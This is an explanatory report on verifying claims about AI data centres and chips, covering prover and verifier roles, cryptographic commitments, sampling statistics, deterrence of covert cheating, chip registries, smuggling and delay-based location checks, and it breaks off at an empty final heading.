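# How to audit and monitor the hardware and software of AI systems and agents

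## What AI verification is and the concepts it uses

AI verification is the practice of checking claims about AI systems, and about the chips they run on, without having to trust whoever makes the claims. For example, a company might say that one of its data centres only serves an approved model. A customer may want to check that the company hasn't substituted a cheaper model, and a regulator may want to check that it runs only the model the regulator approved. A foreign government may also need to check, because it agreed to limit its own AI work only if others do the same. None of them can check the claim by using the service, because the computation happens on the company's hardware and, as *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes, the user sees only the result.

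The company's sentence makes several claims. The first is that the chips are running a finished model, not training a new one. The second is that this model is the approved one. The word "only" adds a third by ruling out any other computing in the building, including work that nobody has mentioned. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, an essay by Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that builds verification equipment, gives very similar examples of claims that governments may want to check.

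### Prover and verifier

The prover is the party that runs the hardware or the model and makes a claim, and the verifier is the party that wants evidence for it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) applies these terms to states. The prover tries to show that it is following an agreement, and the verifier examines whatever information it can get and draws its own conclusion. Two states under one treaty will usually each play both roles.

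A verifier can use satellite images to see a large building and its power lines without the prover's help, but not to see which model runs inside. Harack and colleagues conclude that such unilateral methods are of limited use for checking computations. The verifier therefore needs the prover's cooperation to check the data-centre claim.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) defines verification as checking that all parties follow agreed-on rules. Auditing and monitoring can both help with this. An audit is an examination against stated criteria that ends in a reported conclusion. Monitoring is the continuous or repeated recording of what a system does while it runs. For example, auditors might spend one week a year in a company's data centre, while monitoring equipment would cover the other fifty-one weeks. To verify what the company claims, someone must still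 compare the recordings with the claim.

This report uses "verify" more loosely than computer scientists do when they speak of formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a system has some property. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement for which people can offer evidence and arguments that bear on how likely it is to be true. Most methods in this field provide that kind of evidence, often with a probability attached.

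Verifying a claim is also separate from judging the rule behind it. A verifier might prove that a developer trained a model with fewer than a set number of operations, or that the model scores below a set mark on a test of dangerous abilities. Baker and colleagues point out that somebody still has to work out whether the limit addresses the danger. Similarly, a company could pass a perfect check that its data centre serves only the approved model, but the risk would remain if the approving body had tested for the wrong things.

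Conversely, a rule that many states might want can be very hard to check. Harack and colleagues expect rules on AI-enabled weapons to be verifiable only to a limited extent, even after five years of serious effort.

### What the claims are about

The chip is the lowest layer. Large AI models run on accelerators, chips built to do huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs). Claims about a chip concern whether it exists, where it is, who controls it and what software it started up with. Some chips can support the last claim by attestation, a signed statement about their own hardware and software. Chips also produce telemetry, readings such as power, temperature and memory use.

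A server holds several AI chips, along with ordinary processors, memory and network ports. NVIDIA's DGX B300 server, for example, has eight GPUs. A verifier may need to check that the server contains what the prover declared and that nobody has added a cable.

A cluster is a group of servers wired together to work as one machine. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to uses of thousands of AI chips over several months. The word "only" in the company's claim applies at the cluster level, because verifying it requires an account of every chip in the building and every workload, meaning each computation those chips ran.

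The running model comes next. It consists of a large file of numbers, called weights, and the code that uses them. Verifiers can ask which weights produced a given answer, how the developer arrived at those weights, or how the model behaves. Some of these questions are much harder to answer than others. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, says that verifiers can check the amount of computing power and how it is split between uses, either today or soon. According to the brief, many properties of the most capable models are hard to verify directly, even for their developers, because tools for reading a model's inner workings are not yet good enough.

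An agent is a model connected to tools and software that let it take actions over many steps. Claims about agents concern what they did, including which files they opened, what they sent and to whom, and who had authorised those actions. A verifier cannot learn any of this by confirming the model's weights, because an agent with the same weights could book a train ticket or delete a database.

Finally, the developer, an organisation of people, may claim to have run certain tests before release or to have kept customer data out of training. Evidence for such claims includes documents, interviews and whistleblower reports.

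Evidence about one level does not establish what is happening at the level above. For example, an exact count of chips does not show which model they run. Evidence also depends on the levels below it, so a log of a model's outputs is no more reliable than the machine that wrote it. This is why Harack and colleagues say that reliable digital verification typically requires looking at the whole stack.

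### Training and inference

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words turned into numbers. In a forward pass, the model combines the tokens with its weights layer by layer and produces a score for every possible next token. To answer a question, the software runs a forward pass, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. This process is called inference, and the weights stay fixed throughout. The company in the example says it is only running inference.

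Training changes the weights. The chapter *First Steps* in Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training on GPU clusters, breaks training on a single chip into a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimizer step. The forward pass is the one just described, usually run on text whose continuation is already known, so the software can measure how wrong the model's prediction was. The backward pass computes a gradient for each weight: how fast the error would grow if that weight rose slightly. The optimizer then uses the gradients to update the weights. In the simplest case the rule is

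new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

so a weight of 0.50 with a gradient of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01 becomes 0.48. Training does this to billions of weights, over and over.

Training even a small AI model takes a large amount of computation. A lecture at Linköping University (2025) estimates that training Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on 15 trillion tokens takes about 8 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. At 40% utilisation, this would take roughly 71,600 days on a single A100, an older NVIDIA chip, or about 150 days on the university's cluster of 480 A100s.

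A verifier can look for several differences between training and inference. Pure inference leaves the model's weights unchanged. Chips that train one model together must also keep exchanging gradients, while separate copies of a model that serve different customers don't need to. But training and inference overlap in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model produces answers and the developer updates it according to how well they score, because much of the computation is itself inference.

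### The networks of a cluster

A verifier's view of a cluster depends on how its networks are wired. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, part of the documentation for its DGX SuperPOD clusters, lists four networks. The compute network connects GPUs in different servers. The storage network gives them fast access to data, such as training text and saved copies of the weights. The other two are for management. In NVIDIA's description of its 2019 system, the "in-band" management network connects the servers to each other, to the machines that administer them and to the external network. The "out-of-band" network connects to a small separate controller in each server, which staff can use to restart or diagnose the server when its main software has stopped. Each server in the 2019 system had 800 gigabits per second of capacity for the compute network and at most 200 for storage.

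Traffic between machines inside the cluster is called east-west, and traffic between the cluster and the outside world is called north-south. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes placing network taps, devices that copy or fingerprint the traffic on a cable, on every north-south link. If the company is telling the truth about what it runs, incoming requests and the approved model's answers should account for nearly everything those taps record. The taps make it hard to get a hidden workload's results out of the building, though the paper acknowledges that they do not directly stop the workload. Taps on the east-west cables would capture the numbers that chips exchange during the computation. Either way, the scheme needs physical monitoring of the site, because one unobserved cable defeats it.

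### Hashes, commitments and signatures

The records from such taps contain customers' messages and trade secrets, so the prover will not simply hand them over. Cryptography offers a way to solve this problem.

A hash function turns data of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used one, always gives 64 characters, whether the input is one word or the full weights of a model. The string for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the string for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Anyone who hashes the same input gets the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs that give the same string.

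Suppose that on Monday evening the company logs "Model A, 5,000 requests", hashes the log and gives the verifier the resulting string. On Friday the verifier asks to see the log, hashes it again and compares the two strings. If they match, this is the log from Monday. If someone had changed 5,000 to 4,000, the strings would differ. The string is called a commitment because it binds the company to the data without revealing it.

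Because the log is so short, the verifier could hash every plausible version ("Model A, 4,999 requests", and so on) until one matched, and so learn its contents without permission. To prevent this, the company adds a long random number to the log before hashing it and keeps the number secret until it opens the log.

Suppose the company served Model B on Monday but wrote "Model A". The strings would still match on Friday, because a commitment proves only that the data has not changed since the prover committed to it, not that the data was true.

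Commitments are useful all the same, because the prover has to settle on its account before it learns which parts the verifier will examine. Cankaya and colleagues give the arithmetic. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier picks *k* of them at random, the chance of picking at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If one record in a thousand is false, picking 3,200 at random gives about a 96% chance of including at least one false record, however many records there are in total. This assumes that the verifier recognises a false record on opening it, which takes a further test such as replay (repeating the claimed computation to see whether it gives the claimed result). The intended opponent is what cryptographers call a covert adversary, which *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes as a party that will exploit gaps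 in the checking and complies only when detection is likely. A 96% chance of detection may well be enough to make such a party comply.

The other way to make a commitment more likely to be true is to take the record-keeping away from the prover. If a tap hashes the traffic as it passes, the prover cannot record a day of running Model B as Model A. The verifier uses digital signatures to check that each hash came from the tap. The tap computes a signature for each hash using a private key kept inside it. Anyone with the matching public key can check that a signature fits its hash, but cannot use that key to produce new signatures. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a design along these lines, in which the verifier receives only signed hashes and the underlying data stays with the prover. A valid signature shows only which key signed the hash, so someone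 who extracts the key or feeds the tap false traffic can get valid signatures on false records.

Zero-knowledge proofs avoid much of this reliance on devices but require far more computation. They show that a computation is correct without revealing anything else about its private inputs.

### Where the field came from

Most of these tools are older than modern AI. Their application to AI developers' claims owes a good deal to the April 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues, which grew out of a workshop a year earlier. Its lead authors came from OpenAI, the University of Cambridge and the Mila institute in Montreal, with many others from universities, companies and think tanks. Developers had been publishing ethics principles, and the report's complaint was that these were not binding and that outsiders could rarely tell whether a developer kept to them. It recommended work on ten mechanisms:

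| Group | Mechanisms |
| --- | --- |
| Institutional | Third-party auditing; red team exercises (deliberate attempts to find flaws); bounties for finding bias and safety problems; sharing of AI incidents |
| Software | Audit trails (traceable logs of how people built and ran a system); interpretability; machine learning that protects private data |
| Hardware | Secure hardware for machine learning; precise measurement of computing power; computing power for academic researchers |

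OpenAI announced at the time that it would look to adopt several of them.

The hardware recommendations have progressed the most. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues wrote that secure enclaves, which isolate a running program from the rest of the machine, existed on general-purpose hardware but not on specialised AI chips. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) points to NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips, which support confidential computing, a technology based on the same idea.

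The parties involved in verification changed too. The 2020 report focused mostly on companies answering to users, regulators and each other, and covered arms control in an appendix. Cankaya and colleagues name three major works that set out the later field's open problems: Scher and Thiergart (2024), Harack and colleagues (2025) and Baker and colleagues (2025). All three concern international agreements. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, reviews the methods of the UN's nuclear inspectors to see which might transfer to AI.

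Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of NVIDIA chips. The startup Lucid Computing runs a testbed that a government-funded red team attacks, with a promise to publish the failures. Both systems are small compared with a cluster of 100,000 chips, and experts disagree widely about what the hardware can achieve. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that estimates for on-chip checks that rival states would accept range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

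## Turning a rule into a claim that can be checked

A government might start with the rule that companies may deploy powerful AI models only after a safety review. Nobody can check that rule as written, because it doesn't specify which models it covers, and "deploy" could mean selling a service to the public or letting forty employees try a model in the office. For a single data centre, the rule might become "this site ran only inference on listed models". That claim is much easier to check, though the two sides still have to agree on its scope, the period it covers and what counts as passing.

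To define "this site", both sides need a list of the buildings and the AI chips inside them, including any racks the owner rents out. "Listed models" should refer to a list that the approving body fixed beforehand, for instance as hashes of the approved weights, so that nobody can add a model after running it. "Only inference" is too strict if taken literally, because staff also run hardware tests and ordinary software. Baker and colleagues deal with this by having the prover declare non-AI uses of the chips alongside training and inference.

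The period a claim covers needs a first and a last day, because findings go out of date when the prover changes its systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party audits of leading AI companies, gives examples of well-formed conclusions. One states that the auditors had three weeks and could only send requests to the system from outside.

The pass condition fixes in advance which results count as compliance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes one for limits on training. The prover keeps a registry of what its chips did, the verifier checks it, and the site passes if too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. A site with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. If verified records account for 99% of them, 216,000 are left over. The Linköping University lecture estimated that training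 Llama 3 8B would take a single A100 chip roughly 71,600 days, or about 1.7 million chip-hours. If the site's chips are A100s, the leftover hours would cover about an eighth of that run, but they could easily be enough to fine-tune an existing model (train it a little further). Verifying 99% of chip-hours may therefore be enough to check a rule against training such a model from scratch, but not a rule against fine-tuning one.

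A checkable version of the claim might read:

> From 1 January to 31 March, the 10,000 declared AI chips at this site ran only inference on models whose weights match the list of 31 December, plus declared maintenance. The claim passes if verified records account for at least 99% of chip-hours and 300 randomly chosen records all pass inspection.

Even this version does not cover what people used the models for, so the site could pass while covertly using a permitted model for a forbidden purpose, such as a fraud campaign. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* treats this as the most challenging violation to detect. A government that cares about fraud needs a second claim, backed by evidence about prompts and answers.

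### Four subgoals

Baker and colleagues divide the verification of rules on large-scale AI into four subgoals:

1. **Declared uses are what the prover says they are.** If the site's log says that Model A answered a request, Model A did answer it.
2. **Declared models, data and code have the required properties.** For the site, this means that Model A's weights match the list. Another rule might require a safety test.
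3. **The declarations cover all large-scale computing in known clusters.** No large workload is missing from the log.
4. **There are no hidden clusters.** This includes large collections of chips scattered over many places.

If all four hold, they rule out a large-scale violation. The first two are separate because a prover can keep accurate records and still break a rule. For example, it might log an unapproved model under its real name and hope that nobody compares the log with the list of approved models.

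A narrower claim can require less of this work. The example concerns one site, so the verifier doesn't need to search the rest of the country for hidden data centres, which mostly involves tracking chips. But the fourth subgoal also covers undeclared clusters inside known data centres, so the verifier still has to check the site for them, for example in locked rooms.

A prover who wants to cheat will choose the subgoal where detection is least likely. Suppose the verifier would catch a violation of the first subgoal 95% of the time, the second 90%, the third 80% and the fourth 10%. The chance of catching that prover is then about 10%, and spending money to raise the 95% to 99% would not improve it. Baker and colleagues note an exception, in which a prover might combine a small unlogged workload at a known site with a small hidden cluster, each below the threshold for "large-scale". They suggest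 setting the threshold for each subgoal lower than the overall one, for example at half.

### Six layers of evidence

The same report groups the methods for reaching these subgoals into six layers. Each layer is a set of similar methods that, if they worked fully, could meet all four subgoals without the other layers.

| Layer | What it could contribute at the site | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
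| Security features in the chips | Signed records of the code, model and data that each chip used | Existing chips are probably hackable, and some flaws may require replacing them |
| Network taps | Records of traffic between chips or servers, to compare with the log | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Analog sensors | Power and similar readings that indicate how much computing took place; replay on separate, trusted chips tests the declared part | Small workloads can disappear in the margin of error |
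| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff who know of an unlisted model | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Inconsistent accounts from staff who did not mean to reveal anything | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Evidence from spies, intercepted signals and hacking, even if the prover refuses to cooperate | Other countries can't easily check it |

Baker and colleagues expect provers to be able to get around the three technical layers until research and infrastructure improve substantially. The three layers that rely on people need less preparation. They also help protect the equipment, because tampering with a chip or rewiring a tap requires a person, who might reveal it. Large projects involve many people who could do so. Google DeepMind's Gemini paper, for example, lists 1,254 contributors. This protection would weaken if AI took over more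 of the engineering.

Adding layers helps most when they fail for different reasons. If two layers each catch 70% of violations independently, together they catch 91%. If one bribed technician can disable both the network tap and the power meter, the second layer adds much less. Baker and colleagues describe their layers as "largely independent", but a designer would have to confirm this for a particular site.

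### Who might be cheating

How much of this evidence a verifier needs depends on its threat model, a description of what the prover may be willing and able to do. The threat may be as mild as a careless company whose engineers forgot to log a test cluster. Documents, interviews and some logs may well reveal the omission, since nobody is trying to hide it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* describes four levels of assurance, each with a stricter threat model than the last. At the first, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. At the second, they gather their own evidence over several months but still assume that the areas they sample are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them. At the third, they can detect most concealment, provided that the monitoring equipment works and at least one auditor is honest and competent. The fourth is meant to withstand well-resourced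 cheats, including states, but in January 2026 the paper described it as not yet feasible. The paper's very rough cost estimates run from $300,000–600,000 for an audit at the first level to several million dollars a year at the upper two.

For an agreement between rivals, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* assumes that a government and all its domestic companies are working together to cheat. It also assumes that the verifier may want to steal the prover's weights and data, so a device that protects only the verifier would be unacceptable to the prover.

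Threat models also include guesses about technology, and Harack and colleagues deliberately choose pessimistic ones. They assume that developers can train a large model across many separate data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may quickly reduce the computing needed for the same result. Under these assumptions, small data centres need to be checked as well as large ones.

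A verifier can be too pessimistic about the threats it faces. A customer who only wants to know whether a supplier has swapped in a cheaper model doesn't need physical guards, and a verifier that insists on defences against a hostile state may get no cooperation.

### The covert adversary

Cryptographers traditionally considered two kinds of adversary. A semi-honest adversary follows the rules but tries to learn more than it should from the messages it receives, while a malicious one may do anything. Defences against semi-honest adversaries are efficient but weak, and defences against malicious ones are often too slow to use. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) introduced a type in between, the covert adversary, which is willing to cheat but not to get caught. Aumann and Lindell believe that many parties in business, politics and diplomacy behave this way.

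Their definition includes a deterrence factor, a number above 0 and at most 1. If the factor is 0.5 and a strategy gives the adversary a 10% chance of cheating successfully, the honest parties must have at least a 5% chance (0.5 × 10%) of detecting it. A prover that cheats on one occasion in a hundred can't be caught on the other ninety-nine, so the guarantee has to scale with the chance of successful cheating. Cheating can still succeed under this definition, but any attempt carries a known risk of detection.

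Whether that risk is high enough depends on the stakes. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* draws a simple condition from Aumann and Lindell's work. Cheating does not pay if

chance of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain

Suppose the company would earn $10 million by running an unlisted model for three months, and would lose $50 million in fines and contracts if it were caught. Any chance of detection above 20% should then deter it. If getting caught cost only $8 million, the company would still profit even if it were certain to be caught.

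This calculation lets the cheater keep the $10 million. Aumann and Lindell's strictest definition leaves a cheater with nothing if it gets caught, and they compare the weaker versions to letting a captured bank robber keep the money. If a regulator can confiscate the gain, the company earns it only when it escapes detection, and the condition becomes

chance of detection × cost of getting caught > chance of escape × gain

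With the $50 million penalty, the required chance of detection falls from 20% to about 17%. With the $8 million penalty, a 56% chance is now enough, whereas before even certain detection was not. Unfortunately, money is much easier to take back than a trained model once somebody has copied its weights elsewhere.

A prover who cheats repeatedly is more likely to be caught. If each month of cheating carries an independent 5% chance of detection, the chance over a year is 46%. But the prover may be able to avoid a penalty by blaming a failed check on faulty equipment. If the verifier detects 40% of violations and the prover can explain away half of those, only 20% lead to a penalty, and the company facing a $50 million loss is no longer clearly deterred.

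Between states, the condition is more of a guide than a calculation, because nobody has a reliable figure for the military value of a secret model or the damage from a broken treaty. The working draft leaves open how much covert evasion would matter.

### What 300 clean checks show

The chance of detection often comes from sampling, since replaying every request would cost about as much as running the service a second time. Suppose a share *p* of the site's records conceal violations. Each random draw is clean with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent draws are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. This is where the earlier formula for the chance of drawing at least one violation comes from:

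1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose the verifier inspects 300 records and finds no violations. If 1% of the records were violations, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and it would be lower if the share were higher. The verifier can therefore say with 95% confidence that the violating share is below about 1%. After *n* clean checks, the 95% limit is approximately 3/*n*, so 3,000 clean checks would lower it to about 0.1%. For 99% confidence that the share is below 1%, the verifier needs about 460 clean checks.

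The probability that the site complied is not the 95%, because it also depends on what the verifier believed before the checks. Suppose the verifier believes that either no records are violations or exactly 1% are. If it initially considers these equally likely, 300 clean checks reduce the probability of cheating to about 5%. If it starts out 90% sure that the prover is cheating, the probability is still about 31% afterwards. Rivals with different initial beliefs may therefore reasonably disagree about the same clean sample.

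The total number of records does not appear in the formula. If 100,000 of 10 million records are violations, a verifier who checks 300 records will find at least one violation about 95% of the time. If 10 of 1,000 records are violations, the chance is slightly higher, at 97%, because the verifier never draws the same record twice and the 300 checks cover 30% of the records.

A percentage is therefore a poor way to describe a sampling plan. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents a system that lets customers check fine-tuning and inference that a provider ran on a private model. In its example, the provider has tampered with 10% of 1,000 blocks of computation, and the customer checks 1% of the blocks. Those ten checks give about a 65% chance of detection. With a million blocks and the same tampering rate, checking 1% would mean 10,000 checks, and detection would be practically certain.

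### What the calculation presupposes

The 300 records must come from a complete log. If the company leaves the unlisted model out of its log, the verifier will never find it by sampling the log, however many records it takes. The third subgoal addresses this problem. The verifier needs another account of what the chips did, from network taps or power readings, before it can treat a clean sample of the log as evidence about the site.

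The prover must also not be able to predict which records will be sampled. A verifier who always inspects the first 300 records on a Monday learns only about activity on Monday mornings. The prover therefore commits to its records before the sample is drawn, and the draw should use random numbers that neither side controls.

Finally, the formula holds only if the verifier recognises every violation it samples. If the inspection catches only one violation in ten, the 300 clean checks put an upper bound of about 10% on the violating share, and the verifier needs 3,000 to get back to 1%. These figures also require the misses to be random. If the inspection always misses a certain kind of violation, more samples won't reveal it.

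*Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) tested whether re-running a step in a multi-step AI workflow can verify the record of what it produced. A "recorder" commits to the step's output, and a challenger runs the step again and accepts the record if it is close enough to the new result. The check allows some difference because the same step can produce different wording each time. When the recorder substituted a confident wrong answer, the challenger caught it in 3 of 29 trials with a single re-run (10%) and in 2 of 29 with five re-runs (7%). The trials are too few to conclude that the additional re-runs lowered the detection rate. The paper explains the lack of improvement by noting that more re-runs give a more precise estimate of the distance between the record and an honest result, but do not change that distance. If a false answer falls within the permitted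 distance, more re-runs only make the challenger more confident in accepting it.

Tightening the permitted distance catches more false answers but also rejects more honest ones. If each check wrongly fails an honest record 1% of the time, 300 checks have a 95% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Because the example requires all 300 records to pass, it would fail nearly every honest prover unless the two sides had agreed on how to investigate a failure.

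### Why a small share can still be too much

If the site handled 10 million requests in the quarter, a violating share just under 1% would be nearly 100,000 requests. For some rules this is tolerable, since a customer who got the wrong model in 1% of cases has lost little. But suppose the only violation was a single request in which someone used an unlisted model to help design a biological weapon. The chance that 300 random checks include that request is 0.003%, and the verifier would have to inspect 9.5 million requests to have a 95% chance of finding it.

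The verifier can improve its chance of catching violations that need a lot of computing. A secret training run may be a single entry in a log of jobs, so sampling entries would probably miss it. If the verifier samples chip-hours instead, a run that used 1% of the site's chip-hours has about a 95% chance of appearing in a random sample of 300. The verifier could also inspect every job above a certain size and sample only the rest.

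None of this works for a serious violation that needs little computing, which is partly why Baker and colleagues restrict their analysis to large-scale uses. They think a rule about 90% of a model's training data could be verified, but not necessarily a rule about all of it, since a prover could break the stricter rule with very little computing. For small uses of powerful models, they think network taps or security features in the chips might be enough, because these could in principle record everything. A person or program would then have to screen every record.

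## Finding, counting and locating AI chips

Every check on a workload covers only hardware that the verifier knows about. A verifier could check every record at the example site and still miss 2,000 chips that the same company keeps in a rented building across town, even if the log is accurate and the network taps work perfectly.

To find the rest, the verifier can look for data centres or for chips. Scher and Thiergart recommend doing both, but expect looking for chips to be more reliable. The chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor, whereas covert data centres may be hard to spot, and developers may be able to spread one training run across many small sites.

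Much of the practical work on tracking chips comes from export controls. The US restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) needs to know whether chips that went to Malaysia, for example, are still there. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, review methods that could be ready within about a year. They think the same methods could later help monitor an international agreement.

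### A chip registry

A chip registry lists every chip, who owns it and where it is. It would work in three steps:

1. The manufacturer enters each chip's serial number in the registry, along with the buyer's name.
2. Owners report every sale, move or disposal, which keeps the entry up to date.
3. Inspectors pick serial numbers at random and ask the owners to produce those chips.

The verifier can then subtract the chips accounted for from the total made. If manufacturers have made 1,000,000 chips, owners have declared 940,000 at known sites, and recyclers have confirmed destroying 20,000, then 40,000 are unaccounted for. That is enough to fill four sites the size of the example, and someone has to explain where they are.

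BIS can't do this subtraction yet. According to Avellar and Grunewald, its licence applications and export filings show how many chips exporters have shipped over time, not how many are at a site today. They propose a central registry. Ideally, it would also cover resales between other countries, but those countries would have to cooperate.

In the third step, the company sends its inventory, rack map and shipping records before the inspectors arrive. The inspectors then compare a random sample of serial numbers with the records. If 1% of the registered chips are missing, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

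That figure holds only if inspectors can tell when a chip is missing. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replicas with copied serial numbers to stand in for servers that had already left, and one defendant allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the identity of the people they meet and test whether the equipment runs. A stronger but slower test is to switch on a chip and verify its identity by attestation.

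Inspectors could also have chips sent to them. BIS would pick a serial number at random, and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship that chip to a nearby US embassy or similar office. An owner whose chip was in another country would struggle to meet the deadline. The disruption should be small, since data centres already replace failed chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs in which the operator replaced about 0.45% a year, which would be 45 a year at the example site. The embassies would need secure storage and staff who can identify fake chips, so the programme might start in a few high-risk countries, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

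A video tour, in which staff carry a camera wherever the auditor tells them to, is cheaper than a visit but easier to fake. Avellar and Grunewald rate site visits and return requests as high in effectiveness, and video tours as medium. These ratings are judgements, not measured detection rates.

### Existing stocks and smuggling

The first step of the registry is the easiest, because only a handful of companies design and make cutting-edge AI chips, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The later steps are harder. Avellar and Grunewald describe a few major distributors that sell to many small resellers around the world.

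A registry started today would also leave out the chips people have already bought. Scher and Thiergart suggest that countries declare these chips and let inspectors count them. Inspectors could confirm that the declared chips exist, but they would find it much harder to confirm that the list is complete. Manufacturers' sales records would help, though they often trace chips only until the first resale.

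Estimates of smuggling vary widely. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that C4ADS, a nonprofit, identified $13.4 million worth of NVIDIA GPUs moving through regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025. C4ADS also linked $4.6 billion in hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that US and Singaporean authorities are investigating over suspected diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says NVIDIA has counted every one of the GPUs it deployed. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's AI chips can reportedly be tracked* mentions a $160 million smuggling operation that US authorities shut down, and a *Financial Times* report that $1 billion worth of NVIDIA's AI chips entered China in three months of 2025.

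Adding these figures together would be a mistake, because some count particular shipments, others count purchases that may have been legal, and they may overlap. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, $13.4 million would buy about 450 chips, while $1 billion would buy about 33,000, more than three times as many as the example site has. The smaller quantity may not matter much for a rule about large-scale training, but the larger one certainly would.

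### Locating a chip by signal delay

Inspectors can visit only occasionally, but software could check a chip's location every day. IAPS prefers to estimate its location from how long the chip takes to reply to a message, rather than use GPS. GPS signals may not reach inside a data centre, and IAPS says that someone can fake them with about $200 of equipment.

A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number and sends it back, and the server records the round-trip time *t*. If the chip is at distance *d*, the signal has travelled at least 2*d*. At signal speed *v* it can have covered at most *v* × *t*, so 2*d* ≤ *v* × *t*, and

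*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. For a round trip of 1 millisecond, the upper bound on distance is 200,000 × 0.001 / 2 = 100 km. For 10 milliseconds it is 1,000 km. Radio signals travel faster than light in fibre, so a verifier worried about radio links should use 150 km per millisecond of round-trip time instead.

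Each landmark gives a circle that the chip must be inside, and several landmarks narrow the location to the area where their circles overlap.

An operator can delay a chip's reply but can't make the signal travel faster than its maximum speed. If a chip answers a landmark in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 500 km away over fibre and can't be in Shanghai. A slow reply is much weaker evidence, because the chip might be in Shanghai or the network might be busy. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* argues that deliberate delay would expose the operator, because it makes the chip's possible area suspiciously large. This works only if replies that aren't deliberately delayed are usually fast. Otherwise, the verifier will face constant false alarms.

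Cables don't run in straight lines and routers add delays, which loosens the bound. If a chip is 300 km away and its reply takes 8 milliseconds, the reply time shows only that the chip is within 800 km. Some methods get a tighter estimate by assuming typical network delays, but IAPS warns that an operator with unusually fast private lines could make these estimates wrong.

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tested delay measurements on rented GPUs. In one test, 30 landmarks gave usable times, and the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. This ruled out nine distant cities, including Sydney and New York, but timing alone couldn't distinguish the claimed site in Sofia from Reykjavik. A second test used a worldwide network of measurement probes and placed a GPU within 44 km of its claimed data centre. The nearest probe had a round trip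 of 0.79 milliseconds, which gives a radius of 79 km. The test placed another GPU, which had no probe as close, within 270 km. A landmark's recorded location can also be wrong. One of the 169 probes in the second test reported a physically impossible time, and Alpay and Alpay had to discard it.

Other estimates fall in a similar range. IAPS gives about 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the method. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill of that name, gives a median of about 60 miles. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites 20 miles at best, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. That is easily precise enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, just across the strait.

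The method is also fairly cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmark servers $2.5–12.5 million a year.

### Why the chip needs a key

A fast reply shows only that some device near the landmark answered. A smuggler could move the chip and leave another computer behind to reply, so the chip has to sign the random number with a secret key stored inside it. If someone extracts the key, a different device can send valid replies from the permitted location.

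In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) consider this a real risk because NVIDIA did not design its confidential computing features to resist advanced physical attacks. They suggest identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences instead. Their program makes parts of the GPU race each other and records the order in which they finish. In a test on 24 NVIDIA H200 chips, it identified the correct chip 98.8% of the time from a single run, and every time from the better of two runs.

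Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so a 1% variation in running time would create an uncertainty of 29 milliseconds, or 2,900 km of distance. Tee and Happel acknowledge that the timing must be consistent and that an adversary must not be able to speed up the program. They have not yet shown that the fingerprints stay the same as chips age, heat up or travel.

Even a perfect location check has gaps. Chips can't reply while they are in a crate or a warehouse, and a chip's location doesn't show who is renting it over the internet. A smuggled chip may also stop replying. The verifier can treat that as evidence only if it has a registry of the chips that should reply and a rule about how long they can go without replying.

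### Location checks in late 2026

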